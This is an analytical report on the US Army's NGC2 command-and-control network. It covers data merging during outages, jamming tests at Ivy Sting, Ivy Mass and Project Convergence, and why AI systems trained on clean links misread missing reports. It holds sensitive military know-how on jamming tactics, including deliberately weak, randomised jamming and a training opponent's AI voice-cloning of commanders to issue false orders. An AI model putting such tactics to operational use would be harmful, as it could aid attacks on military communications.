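The simplest example is a list of sightings that units only ever add to. If unit A has sightings 1 and 2 and unit B has 2 and 3, both have 1, 2 and 3 after merging, and receiving the same update twice does no harm. For a count of shells fired, each brigade keeps its own subtotal, and each headquarters adds up the highest subtotal it has received from each brigade. If brigade A has fired 40 shells and brigade B 25, every headquarters gets a total of 65.

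The launcher's record is harder, because A and B changed the same field in incompatible ways. *DSON* describes a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) that Helsing, a German defence company, released for networks with poor links. The CRDT labels each change with the computer that made it and a sequence number, and tracks which earlier changes that computer had seen, so the computers don't need synchronised clocks. If B had seen A's update before writing its own value, B's value replaces A's. If neither had seen the other's update, the software keeps both values and leaves the application to choose between them.

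When one user deletes an item while another changes it, the system's designers must decide whether wrongly losing the item is worse than wrongly keeping it. Helsing's design keeps the item, which is the safer outcome for a minefield on a map. But if one brigade destroys a target and deletes it while another is correcting its position, the target stays on the map and may be struck again.

CRDTs also use bandwidth. Sending each operation separately keeps messages small, but Helsing notes that every operation then has to arrive in order, so the backlog grows for as long as the network is split. Sending the whole record each time tolerates lost messages, but the record is far too large for a tactical radio. Helsing therefore sends small sets of changes that merge the same way full copies do. The network software then has to work out which changes each device is missing. Peat, an open-source project,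 uses CRDTs to synchronize servers and phones running ATAK, a map application for soldiers.

### Conflicts that no merge can settle

Merging logs corrects the records but cannot undo what units did while they were disconnected. If two brigades each fire their last missile at the same launcher, the merged log will correctly show two missiles fired, but neither brigade will have one left.

When headquarters reconnect, the software that merges their records can miss some conflicts. One headquarters may have cleared a helicopter to fly through a valley while another approved artillery fire across it. The approvals are separate records, so the software merges them without flagging a conflict, even though together they endanger the helicopter. The shells may also have been fired before the records are merged.

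Dividing authority before a link fails prevents headquarters that lose contact from making conflicting decisions. One headquarters controls each block of airspace, one brigade is responsible for each group of targets, and each brigade has its own share of the missiles. This division reduces flexibility. If two brigades get five missiles each, they cannot both commit the same missile, but a brigade that needs seven has to manage with five even if its neighbour needs only one.

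Different data should follow different rules. Units should be able to update their maps throughout a network partition, because a wrong symbol can be corrected. The system should refuse actions that nobody can undo unless the unit already has the authority to take them or can reach someone who does. Refusing also carries a risk, since an enemy launcher that escapes may fire again.

### How far a silent vehicle could have gone

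Even after copies of a map are merged correctly, they can all be out of date. A vehicle that can move at 30 km/h and last reported ten minutes ago may be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last position, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the area is about 314 square kilometres. To keep it below one square kilometre, headquarters would need a report about every 68 seconds.

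Terrain usually narrows down where a vehicle could be. A truck that has to stay on a single road is somewhere on a 10-kilometre stretch of it, which a drone could search quickly. For an artillery officer who has to rule out friendly vehicles near a target, it is still safer to assume the truck could be anywhere in the circle.

When a unit loses its link, its symbol on the map goes out of date. Lattice, made by the American company Anduril and now part of NGC2, gives every object on the map an expiry time and deletes the object when that time passes, according to Anduril's *Entities overview*. If the expiry time is short, a friendly platoon disappears from the map during an outage, and an officer may think it is safe to fire there. If it is long, the symbol stays in place after the platoon has moved. It would be better to draw a circle that grows to show how far the platoon could have moved,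 although a few dozen units without links would soon cover the map with overlapping circles.

### The design of NGC2

NGC2 combines many of these methods in four layers. GAO describes a transport layer that moves data by radio and satellite, an infrastructure layer that supplies computers and storage, a data layer that gives every application a common source of information, and an application layer that contains the tools soldiers use. Each layer needs the ones below it. Joe Welch told reporters that computing is much harder to provide in the field and that the data and applications fail if the computing fails, according to Breaking Defense's *The ‘technology stack’ driving the Army’s next-gen C2 plans*.

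The army puts computers in vehicles so that applications keep running without the cloud. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes "hubs", vehicles that run applications locally under DDIL, and "spokes", vehicles that use a hub's applications. Ellis's Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, was the 4th Infantry Division's main hub, and the spokes included tanks and lighter trucks. If the division loses its satellite link, a tank crew can still use the applications on any hub it can reach by radio.

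A crew using an application hosted on a hub loses the application if it loses access to the hub, unless its own device can run a copy. Anduril's *Principles* tells developers to write "local-first" software that assumes the network may be unavailable. More local copies mean fewer sudden failures, but each copy needs power and storage and has to be synchronised later. A hub also deserves more protection than an ordinary vehicle, because destroying it affects every spoke that depends on it.

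The army has been trying for years to decide how much data to carry forward. In 2019 an official compared data to fuel and suggested that a unit might need "72 hours worth of data" (Breaking Defense, 2019). The size of that supply depends almost entirely on video. Position reports from 1,000 units every minute for 72 hours come to 432 megabytes, which fits on a phone. A single video feed at 1 Mbit/s comes to about 32 gigabytes over the same period, and a division may have many feeds. In May 2025 Ellis was still asking whether units needed hours' or days' worth of data, and wanted to measure what each staff section used during exercises, according to DefenseScoop's *Data and integration will be ‘core’ of Army’s Next-Gen C2*.

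At the same event, Kaloostian said that units would not be able to send all their sensor data back to the cloud for analysis. Yet at an exercise that November, drone video went to the cloud, where target-recognition software could use it, Ellis said in the U.S. Army transcript. That is a sensible way to develop a prototype, but it doesn't show that a cut-off unit could recognise targets by itself. The U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* likewise lists offline logistics analysis as a feature to expect at later events.

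Soldiers who make calls over the internet also lose voice service when the connection fails, unless a nearby server can take over. Ellis said in May 2025 that the army had not solved this problem. The simple answer is to keep some ordinary radios, which need no server, and to keep practising with them.

In June 2026 the army settled on a common data layer that links vehicles to the cloud through Lattice and Foundry, which is made by the American software company Palantir, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). An application publishes information to the nearest Lattice computer, which shares it with the others it can reach. According to Anduril's documentation, the computers' pictures will "eventually" become consistent, so Lattice is designed to keep data available when links fail, even if those pictures differ for a time.

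Developers face a smaller version of the same trade-off when they send data to Lattice. They can publish objects one at a time and get a confirmation for each, or stream them faster without confirmation. If a stream breaks, unsent messages may be lost. That may be acceptable for routine position reports, because another will follow within a minute, but it isn't for a call for fire.

### Command posts in several places

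The 4th Infantry Division used to fight from three large command posts, largely because its staff had to gather around the satellite dishes. Smaller terminals now fit on individual vehicles, so the staff can spread out. DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* describes planners who worked kilometres apart in May 2026 and coordinated by text, video and shared drawings. If one site drops out, the network sends traffic through the others. One officer, Major Dave Hickox, could set up or take down a site in about 30 minutes and knew only the rough locations of the officers he worked with.

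Rerouting can restore connections between sites, but it can't replace lost staff. If a missile hits the site where the logistics planners work, the other sites can still talk to each other, but none of them may know how to plan tomorrow's fuel deliveries. Redundancy also requires a second team that can take over and has recent copies of the first team's work. Divisions rarely have enough spare staff for this.

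Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, doubts that spreading out and moving is enough. He told DefenseScoop that being able to move in 30 minutes helps little against drones that can find and strike a target within seconds, and he favours hiding in cities and underground. His objection seems right for a front with as many drones as Ukraine's. But thick concrete also blocks radio signals, so an underground headquarters needs cables to antennas some distance away. Ellis's Stryker could already connect to a building through about 400 metres of fibre.

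According to GAO, army officials put the cost of equipping the 4th Infantry Division with all four layers of NGC2 at more than $1 billion. The application and data layers, which contain most of the merging and synchronising software, made up only about 11% of the army's 2026 request for NGC2.

### Recovering from an outage

Chan and colleagues divide recovery into four steps: detect the break, judge whether it is reversible, reconnect, and resynchronise the data.

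Detecting a broken link quickly means accepting more false alarms. Suppose 40 platoons report every minute and each report independently has a 90% chance of arriving. If the software raises an alarm after three missed reports in a row, the staff gets about 50 false alarms a day. If it waits for five, the staff gets only one every two days but learns of a real break two minutes later. The U.S. Army notes that after an alarm, soldiers have to find out whether the cause is a broken cable, faulty equipment or an attack.

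The cause of an outage affects how to respond, because jamming is often reversible and the loss of a relay is not. Chan and colleagues point out that during a short interruption it may be best to work disconnected until the link returns. Sending a relay team up a hill makes little sense if the link will be back before the team arrives. Nobody knows during an outage how long it will last, so a PACE plan should specify how long to wait before switching.

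A unit may reconnect by finding another route, putting up an antenna or turning to a fallback in its PACE plan. If the enemy is still jamming or sending false signals, the unit has to deal with that first, or it may lose the new link as well.

Resynchronising can take longer than the outage. Messages pile up while a link is down, and once it returns, only its spare capacity can clear them. The backlog from a two-hour outage takes two hours to clear if normal traffic uses half the link's capacity, and eight hours if it uses 80%.

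Sending the most useful data first shortens the wait when a link returns. After 12 hours without contact, 40 platoons have stored 28,800 position reports, which take 24 minutes to send at 16 kbit/s. Sending only the latest report from each platoon takes two seconds. Chan and colleagues want armies to decide the sending order in advance and put the most important data first, in case the link fails again.

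Intelligence analysts may still need the older reports to work out where an enemy unit came from, and engineers need large amounts of past data to train machine-learning systems. Lattice's map service keeps only the current picture, so another part of the system has to store the history and send it when the link has little traffic. Otherwise the army needs enough computing power near the front to use the data there.

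People have to settle conflicting reports that the software cannot, such as when one brigade saw a launcher that another reported destroyed. If an outage leaves 200 such conflicts and each takes a minute to check, one officer needs more than three hours to check them all. Until somebody has checked the launcher, the safest course is to treat it as still able to fire.

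## How has the US Army's new command system held up under jamming?

The U.S. Army tested NGC2 against jamming in a series of exercises in 2026, mostly with the 4th Infantry Division. Jamming slowed units and cut some off for a time, but no public account describes it disabling the whole network. Jamming was most effective when it was weak enough for soldiers to mistake it for a fault in their own equipment. The Army has published almost no failure rates, so it is hard to say how much worse the division fought as a result.

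### Early tests

In spring 2024, the army held the fourth capstone, or large event, of Project Convergence, one of its main series of experiments with new technology. Officials reported sharing data at record rates, but the network was "essentially pristine", according to Defense News' *How an experiment in New Jersey could shape the Army's future network* (2024). NetModX, a later experiment in New Jersey, let the army try its technology on a worse network.

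The army also tried out C2 Fix, the equipment package that preceded NGC2, with several divisions in 2024 and 2025. GAO reports that one lesson was that the commercial kit needed strengthening and waterproofing to cope with mud, mountains and dense forest.

The most controlled test was probably the "Radio Rodeo" of March and April 2026. Army engineers tested vehicle radios from more than half a dozen companies under simulated DDIL in a laboratory, then repeated the tests outdoors among other radio traffic. Each company received a detailed report on its own radio, but *'Radio Rodeo' leverages C5ISR Center expertise, facilities to improve NGC2 tech* (Feeney, 2026) gives no scores. Even with scores, the tests would describe only individual radios, and a network of good radios can still fail because of its software or its users.

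### Ivy Sting 4: one simulated jammer

The 4th Infantry Division developed NGC2 through a series of exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, called Ivy Sting. The fourth ended on 6 February 2026 after more than two weeks in the field and was the largest up to then, according to the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026). The exercise raised the number of artillery systems that could fire through the network from one to six.

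In one scenario, a simulated jammer cut off a cavalry squadron, a roughly battalion-sized unit, from the division's cloud. The squadron had to find the jammer without a satellite feed and destroy it with mortars. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) quotes the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, as saying the squadron could still track the battle and carry out its tasks. Once it reconnected, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions.

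This is encouraging evidence that vehicles can run NGC2's applications without the cloud, but weaker evidence about resynchronisation, because Scott did not say how long the squadron was cut off or whether its records conflicted with the division's.

Testers had trouble disrupting the network. Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*, which summarizes a Business Insider report on what appears to be the same exercise, says the system rerouted traffic and would "heal itself". The army had to disable some features to put it under real stress.

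The army's test command reached a similar conclusion about an Ivy Sting held in January and February. According to GAO, the command found the transport layer resilient and effective but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". If a network can reroute around every attack, testers learn that it survives those attacks but not how much stronger an attack would have to be to break it. Disabling features shows how soldiers cope with an outage, but it doesn't answer that question either, because the army will presumably go to war with those features switched on.

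The scenario was also simpler than a real battle because destroying one jammer ended the jamming. According to the U.S. Army, engineers who tested the division later that spring pointed out that an enemy will have many jammers, so jamming will continue at lower intensity after a unit destroys the closest one. Suppose a radio is 5 kilometres from a friendly sender and 5 kilometres from a jammer, with three more jammers 10 kilometres away, all transmitting at equal power in open space. On a 25 kHz channel, Shannon's limit is about 16 kbit/s. Destroying the nearest jammer raises it to about 31 kbit/s, still less than a fifth of the limit at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

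### Ivy Mass: a dozen jammers and 11 cyber teams

The next exercise, Ivy Mass, was much harder. Bailey and Walker report that in April and May 2026 an armoured brigade and a Stryker brigade, with another brigade in support, fought a live opponent across Fort Carson and the Piñon Canyon training area.

Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* describes the threat through a reporter who joined the attacking side. The Army wanted to imitate a war with China in the Pacific, so it used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber red teams, which play the attacker and look for weaknesses. Soldiers could carry some of the jammers up mountains to extend their reach. The largest, MAMBA-E, needed a trailer.

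Units at Ivy Mass faced real jamming, whereas in many exercises controllers only tell a unit that the enemy is jamming it. Domestic restrictions prevented the army from jamming GPS, so it used other devices to reproduce the effects.

It also simulated the loss of satellite and mobile-phone links with a small box called the real-time network effects emulator (RNEE). Technicians wire the box into a vehicle's communications system, where it can block or degrade low-orbit satellite and 4G or 5G connections. The box transmits nothing, so civilian users nearby notice nothing, and engineers can repeat the same outage after a software update to see whether it helped. According to the U.S. Army, engineers worked with vehicle commanders during the exercise to trace faults, passed the faults to the companies for repair, and tested the repairs in a laboratory.

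The emulator can test whether a network reroutes its traffic, but not whether soldiers can find and destroy the source of the interference, because it gives them nothing to detect. A crew that switched on its sensing equipment during an emulated outage would have found no jammer and could reasonably have decided that its own equipment was broken.

### Why weak jamming worked better

The opposing force at Ivy Mass had great success when it slowed the division's communications without cutting them off. Soldiers who knew they were under attack switched on equipment to analyse the jamming, but those whose network was merely slow blamed a fault and began troubleshooting instead of using their countermeasures. Their data arrived late, and the troubleshooting distracted them from the battle.

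Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, also varied the jamming at random to add to the confusion. He told Breaking Defense that partial jamming was "more helpful than just shutting it down", because a brigade will find workarounds if an outage lasts long enough.

The soldiers' mistake was understandable. In a hypothetical example, a prototype network slows down six times a day, five times because of software faults or poor satellite coverage and once because of jamming. A crew that always blames its equipment will be right five times out of six. If engineers fix four of the five ordinary faults, jamming causes half of the remaining slowdowns, and it makes sense to check for a jammer every time. Making NGC2 more reliable in everyday use would therefore also make jamming easier to notice.

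A PACE plan may not help when a link is slow but still usable, because it covers what soldiers should do when a link becomes unusable. One remedy would be a fixed threshold for checking for jamming. For example, the crew would check whenever a link ran at less than half its usual speed for ten minutes, whatever they believed the cause to be.

The Army is developing software for NGC2 that looks for patterns in the network and warns users when jamming is probably causing a slowdown. General Ellis, the division's commander, said that "we're not going to tech our way out of this problem" and put more weight on tactics, such as moving to higher ground at the first sign of interference.

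Better equipment would still help. A warrant officer in one of the brigades said that its soldiers' portable sensor, the Terrestrial Layer System Manpack, had difficulty at certain frequencies. The brigade could not fully assess some of the jamming without help from the division, so even a crew that suspected an attack might have been unable to confirm it.

Brasher's conclusion seems right for a battle that lasts days, but probably not for a short attack, because workarounds take time. An enemy who needs the defenders out of contact for only half an hour may do better to jam as hard as possible. The evidence is also thin, consisting of what one reporter saw and heard from participants. The army has not published how many messages or fire missions each kind of jamming delayed.

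An engineer on the emulator team told the U.S. Army that the exercise produced hundreds of reports up the chain of command about overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise. Soldiers therefore got far more practice than usual, but it is unclear whether they became better at it because nobody has said how often they tried and failed. The count also leaves out crews that never realised an enemy was jamming them.

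A skilled enemy may be able to do more than the opposing force did in Ivy Mass. That force came from the same division as the soldiers it attacked, and Brasher said it was only moderately more experienced than they were. But many of those soldiers were facing electronic warfare for the first time and would presumably do better the second time. General Kaloostian, who directed the attacks, wants units to train against small, cheap jammers at their home bases rather than wait for a major exercise.

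The 25th Infantry Division, the other test unit, used C2 Fix hardware with a second NGC2 software prototype in a series of exercises called Lightning Surge, which the army planned to run throughout 2026, according to GAO. The army does not seem to have released any jamming results from the series.

### What a professional opponent can do

Brigades visiting the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, face a much more practised enemy, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the opposing force there full time. Captain Jake Thomas, who heads its information warfare section, has spent seven years with the regiment at eight to ten simulated battles a year, or roughly 56 to 70 in all, according to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026). Nearly all the visiting brigades in those years would have used the army's older networks, so the regiment's experience is mainly evidence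 about the systems NGC2 has to improve on.

The regiment has jammers ranging from backpack models to copies of high-powered Russian systems, but its officers say they can't completely shut down a visiting unit's communications. This is credible because they have little reason to understate their own success. The jammers can, however, force units onto backups that carry far less information. Instead of a digital map that updates almost continuously, soldiers may have crackling voice calls or short text messages. Reports take longer to travel between levels of command, decisions slow down, and parts of the brigade attack separately.

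A simple model of combat, Lanchester's square law, shows why that delay matters. It treats a force's fighting strength as proportional to the square of its size. If three companies attack two equally good companies together, the attackers win with the equivalent of 2.2 companies left (the square root of 9 − 4). If the same three attack one at a time, the defenders beat each in turn and still have one company left (the square root of 4 − 1 − 1 − 1). Real battles are much more complicated, but the model shows how a brigade can receive every order and still lose because the orders arrived late.

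The regiment sends information over every means in its PACE plan all the time, so losing one doesn't slow it down. Its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, also credits junior leaders who switch between means without waiting for technical staff. Visiting brigades would find this hard to copy because they get much less practice. Sending everything several ways also uses more capacity and gives an enemy more signals to locate.

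An enemy can also exploit a working link. The regiment tunes in to visiting units' drone video, which sometimes shows the operator's coordinates, and then launches a simulated strike. It has also used AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices and give false orders. A brigade that measured only how many of its messages arrived would miss both problems.

### Capstone 6: a whole division in the desert

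The army tested NGC2 against this regiment from 20 to 29 July 2026, at Project Convergence Capstone 6. A normal exercise at the centre involves about 4,000 soldiers. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026) put the number for this one at 9,700, while officials later said about 8,900. A peak of about 1,500 metres and other rocky high ground blocked radio signals, and the temperature had reached 41°C shortly before the start. The army wanted more evidence on "auto-PACE", software that moves traffic between fallback links automatically. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, the event focused on the 4th Infantry Division's use of NGC2 in division-scale operations.

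A team of more than 100 people added simulated forces, including neighbouring divisions. Borgeson (2026) explains in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that the simulation mainly produced messages, and the team could send more of them to increase the load on the network. This tests congestion well but jamming poorly. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the team, said the army was still working on ways to simulate complex DDIL. Timm hoped to have a fuller model of "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and cyberattack, by the next experiment.

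Officials called the event a success. Joe Welch, who oversees the army's purchases of command systems, reported the first two results below, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). Ellis reported the other two in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*.

| Reported result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Connectivity stayed strong although the enemy contested it persistently | What share of messages arrived, and how late |
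| Soldiers took part in more than 2,000 fire missions | How many took place under jamming, and how many failed |
| The division processed each target in under four minutes | How long this took under jamming, or with the old system |
| One command post leader saw 60% more artillery and other fires | What the increase was measured against |

Ellis attributed the 60% increase to better targeting and better use of data. He may well be right, but the division's exercise was also one of the largest of its kind, and an unusual number of units could request fire. None of the four results measures how much performance NGC2 loses when an enemy jams it.

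Reporters saw connectivity trouble temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The cause could have been jamming, terrain, heat or a software fault. Other soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Whiteboard maps are a sensible precaution for experienced users too.

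Welch said the heat had exposed weaknesses in NGC2's power supply, and the army began to look for other equipment. If a vehicle that hosts applications for others overheats, the others lose access, just as they would if an enemy jammed the vehicle.

The companies that supply NGC2 provide even less evidence. L3Harris (2026), whose radios formed part of the network at Capstone 6, describes a mesh "resistant to jamming and intercept attempts" but gives no figures. The company has a commercial interest in promoting its radios. Army officials also have an interest in the programme's success, though they have been more open about its faults.

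The army may well have better data, since more than 100 assessors collected measurements and observations during the event. It also has reason to keep some of it secret, because a table showing which jammer disrupted which radio at what distance would be very useful to an enemy. But the army could publish the share of fire missions that succeeded with and without jamming, which would reveal much less.

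### "Ready to scale"

On 29 July, the last day of the event, the army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. The assessors can hardly have finished analysing their data by then, so the decision must have rested largely on the earlier exercises and on what leaders had seen in the desert. Ellis was more cautious in the same announcement, calling the system "functional but not optimized". Parts of it might not go forward at all, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

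Three weeks later GAO questioned whether the army knew what scaling would involve. The army had no detailed schedule showing which units would receive NGC2 in each year after 2027 and no estimate of its lifetime cost. GAO recommended that it produce both. The findings cast doubt on how soon most soldiers will have NGC2. They don't contradict the army's claim that the technology works, because the auditors examined plans and budgets and did not test how well the network resists jamming.

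The Pentagon accepted both recommendations but said the army had already dealt with much of the problem. In its reply, quoted in DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*, it said that a schedule now lists units by year and that the gap "is no longer a limiting factor". Army cost officials were still checking an estimate. The projections assume NGC2 "remains fully resourced", which is a large assumption. At the 4th Infantry Division's price of more than $1 billion, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion before the army paid for any corps headquarters or maintenance. Light divisions should be cheaper and armoured ones more expensive.

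I Corps was the next formation due to receive the whole system. On 13 October its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said that equipping the corps by the end of fiscal year 2027 depended on resources outside its control. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Congress had not yet settled the funding. The army had nevertheless just awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue developing the common data software.

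III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving part of NGC2 in September. It is getting the new radios, satellite antennas and computers and handing in its old WIN-T equipment, but the data and application layers will come later, according to Lawrence (2026) in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. The 4th Infantry Division tested the full system, so its tests are a reasonable guide to how the corps's radios and satellite links will perform, but a poor one to how well the corps's staff will work when cut off from the cloud.

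New units may also have less time to learn the system. The 4th Infantry Division worked with NGC2 for about ten months before Capstone 6, often with the companies' engineers beside its soldiers, and some of those soldiers still failed to recognise jamming at Ivy Mass. Welch told a conference in August that later units may not get as much time at the start, but was confident that they could adopt the system without neglecting their other training. The army plans to take NGC2 to Capstone 7 in 2027. A brigade that has had the equipment for only a few weeks would test it more realistically there than the division that helped to design it.

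## Why do AI systems trained with good communications fail when links degrade?

When links degrade, an AI system at a headquarters makes more mistakes for two reasons. Some of the information it needs never arrives, and no system could recover it. The system may also misinterpret what does arrive, because it was trained only with good communications.

Suppose a drone photographs a bridge, but jamming stops the photograph from reaching headquarters. The bridge's condition should then be treated as unknown. A route planner trained on complete reports might instead treat the bridge as intact because it has received no report of damage. Better training could have prevented that mistake, but headquarters would still not know whether the bridge was standing.

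If a system is as good as possible on good links, its extra error on bad links has two parts:

extra error = (best possible error on bad links − best possible error on good links) + (system's error on bad links − best possible error on bad links)

The difference in the first brackets is lost information. The rest is mismatch error, which comes from using a system in conditions it was not trained on.

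Mismatch error, which arises when a system is trained with better communications than it has in use, can account for most of the performance lost when links degrade. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in a computer game with perfect messages, then dropped 90% of the messages. In one scenario, the win rate fell from 57.9% to 13.5%. Adding a module trained to fill the gaps raised it to 52.5%, even though no more messages got through.

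### Distribution shift on a network

Machine-learning researchers attribute mismatch error to distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. If X is the input and Y is what the system has to predict, distribution shift means that

P_training(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

A change in the world, such as the enemy fielding a new tank, can cause such a shift. The network can also cause one while the enemy stays the same, because the system works from the data that reaches it, which can differ from what the sensor recorded.

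Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) define this case formally in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. The system receives X̃ = X ⊙ ξ, where X is a list of readings, ξ is an equally long list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. A reading that arrives keeps its value, and a lost one becomes zero. Missingness shift occurs when the pattern of losses changes but the joint distribution of X and Y, the value to be predicted, stays the same.

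The motivating case was a set of hospital records in which only 40.5% of adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination entry, although at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many of the patients without an entry had been vaccinated, but nobody had told the hospital.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a change in the pattern of missing data can make a predictor useless even if the information still arrives. In one of their examples, two readings carry the same information, but during training the first almost always arrives and the second almost never does. The best linear predictor therefore relies entirely on the first. If the pattern reverses, its predictions are no better than guessing the average.

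When a PACE plan shifts reports from satellite to radio, a system that learned to take enemy strength from the satellite feed may give almost no weight to the same figure sent by radio.

Predictions can also become far worse than guessing the average. Suppose software estimates the number of real tanks by subtracting the number of decoys from the number of tank-shaped objects. With 40 objects and 35 decoys, it gets five. If the decoy count goes missing and the software treats it as zero, it gets 40. Zhou and colleagues show that there is no limit to how much worse than guessing the average such errors can be.

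A flag that marks each reading as received or lost removes the ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with flags, the right answer for any given input stays the same when the loss rate changes, so a system trained on some losses has a good basis for handling higher loss rates. But flags do little for a system trained with good communications, because its training data contain no lost readings. The proof also assumes that losses are random or depend only on things the system can always observe. Jamming often violates that assumption, because an enemy jams the areas where it is hiding something.

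### When silence looks like safety

In a command system, zero often has a specific meaning, such as no enemy on the road or no friendly troops near the target. A system that reads a missing report as zero therefore treats a communications failure as information about the battlefield.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30% chance that an enemy unit is waiting on a road. The commander receives no report from a roadside sensor, which sends one 95% of the time if the enemy is there and 5% of the time if not.

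With perfect links, the sensor's silence is strong evidence that the road is clear. The chance that the enemy is there and the sensor misses it is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. The chance that the road is clear and the sensor stays silent is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665. If the sensor is silent, the probability that the enemy is there is therefore 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.665), or about 2%.

If each report has only a 40% chance of getting through, silence is much weaker evidence that no enemy is there. The chance of hearing nothing is 1 − 0.95 × 0.4, or 62%, if an enemy is there and 98% if not. The probability of an enemy is then 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.686), or about 21%.

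If the enemy jams every report from the place it occupies and other links work, headquarters never receives a report from a place where the enemy is present. When headquarters hears nothing, the probability that the enemy is there is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.665), or about 31%, so silence is now weak evidence of an enemy.

A system trained on perfect links gives a 2% probability that the enemy is there each time. The table compares it with the best possible system for each condition. Error is the average squared difference between the probability given and the truth, which is 1 if the enemy is there and 0 if not.

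| Links | Right answer after silence | Lowest possible error | Error of the system trained on perfect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 40% of reports arrive, at random | 21% | 0.159 | 0.191 |
| Enemy jams reports from its own position | 31% | 0.207 | 0.315 |

Always answering that there is a 30% chance of an enemy, without using any sensor, gives an error of 0.21. When reports are lost at random, the system trained on perfect links still does slightly better than that, and most of its extra error comes from the lost information. Under targeted jamming, it does much worse than having no sensor. One reason is that the only reports that get through are false alarms, and after each one the system gives an 89% chance of an enemy when the correct answer is zero.

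The difference is large enough to change a decision. A commander who sends convoys only where the risk is below 5% would use this road in all three cases, expecting about two enemy units on 100 silent roads. There would actually be about 21 with random losses and 31 with targeted jamming.

The sensor could send a regular "nothing seen" message so that headquarters can distinguish a sensor with nothing to report from a failed link. These messages use bandwidth, and each one gives the enemy another chance to locate the sensor.

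### Battlefield losses are not random

Deleting some training data at random is an obvious way to prepare a system for bad links. In the example, this would raise the system's answer from 2% to 21%, closer to the 31% that is correct under targeted jamming. The improvement doesn't last if the silence continues.

Suppose the sensor scans the road ten times, independently, and headquarters hears nothing. A system trained on perfect links would put the chance of an enemy at about one in 14 trillion. One trained on random losses would put it at 0.4%. If the enemy is jamming its own position, the right answer is 42%. Training on random losses therefore only delays the mistake. (Real losses also come in bursts, so ten silences in a row are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.)

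A dead link can be better evidence of the enemy's location than the sensor itself. If links fail only where the enemy is, a headquarters that knows a link is dead also knows that the enemy is there. *Jamming as Information* (Khovanova, 2008) makes this point from the jammer's side. Jamming hides a plane's position but reveals that something is going on, and jamming by exact rules reveals more. A careful enemy would therefore jam some empty valleys too, and hills and equipment faults also break links where there is no enemy. In practice, a dead link should usually raise suspicion that the enemy is present but not confirm it.

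Designers of radar trackers have studied silence as evidence for years. *Split Happens!*, a 2022 paper on tracking, calls the absence of a detection "negative information", because it suggests the target is outside the area the sensor can see. Jamming complicates this inference. *Adaptive Phased-Array Tracking in ECM using Negative Information* compares five trackers following a manoeuvring target through a jammed region. The only ones that kept track of it accounted for both the missing detections and the jammer's effect on the accuracy of the remaining measurements. These were conventional trackers, but a learned system would also need to account for both.

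Friendly reports are not lost at random either. A platoon pinned down behind a ridge is less likely to get a report out than one resting beside its headquarters, so software that estimates casualties or ammunition from the reports that arrive will tend to be too optimistic on the worst days.

### Old, damaged and conflicting inputs

A system may also receive a report that was accurate when sent but is now out of date. Suppose software that warns artillery crews about nearby friendly troops was trained on positions no more than a minute old. If the link fails for 20 minutes, a platoon on foot may move 1.7 kilometres from its last reported position, but the software will still draw the same narrow safety margin around that position.

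*Timely Communications for Remote Inference* (Shisher, Sun and Hou, 2024) shows that error grows steadily with the age of the data when the newest observation contains nearly everything the past can reveal about the present. With other data, it may not. If an enemy patrol drives the same loop every hour, a sighting from 60 minutes ago is a better guide to its position than one from 30 minutes ago, so giving the newer sighting more weight would be a mistake.

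Telling a system how old its data is can help. *Learning and Communications Co-Design for Remote Inference Systems* (2023) cites simulations in which neural networks that received the age of each input could outperform networks that did not. It also notes that a longer video clip contains more information but takes longer to transmit, so it may be out of date on arrival.

Imagery adds a different problem, because units often have to compress it. A unit with a 16 kbit/s radio might reduce a photograph to 100 kilobytes to send it in 50 seconds. If a vehicle that was 60 pixels long shrinks to six, the information that distinguishes a tank from a truck is lost, and no recogniser can restore it. Compression can also cause mismatch error by adding false edges and blocks, which a recogniser trained on sharp photographs may mistake for parts of a vehicle.

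Damage in transit usually shows up as gaps in the data. Hu and colleagues explain that digital systems attach an error-detecting code to each packet and discard any packet that fails the check. Video software often fills the gap with the matching part of an earlier frame, so the picture looks complete but may show a vehicle that has already left.

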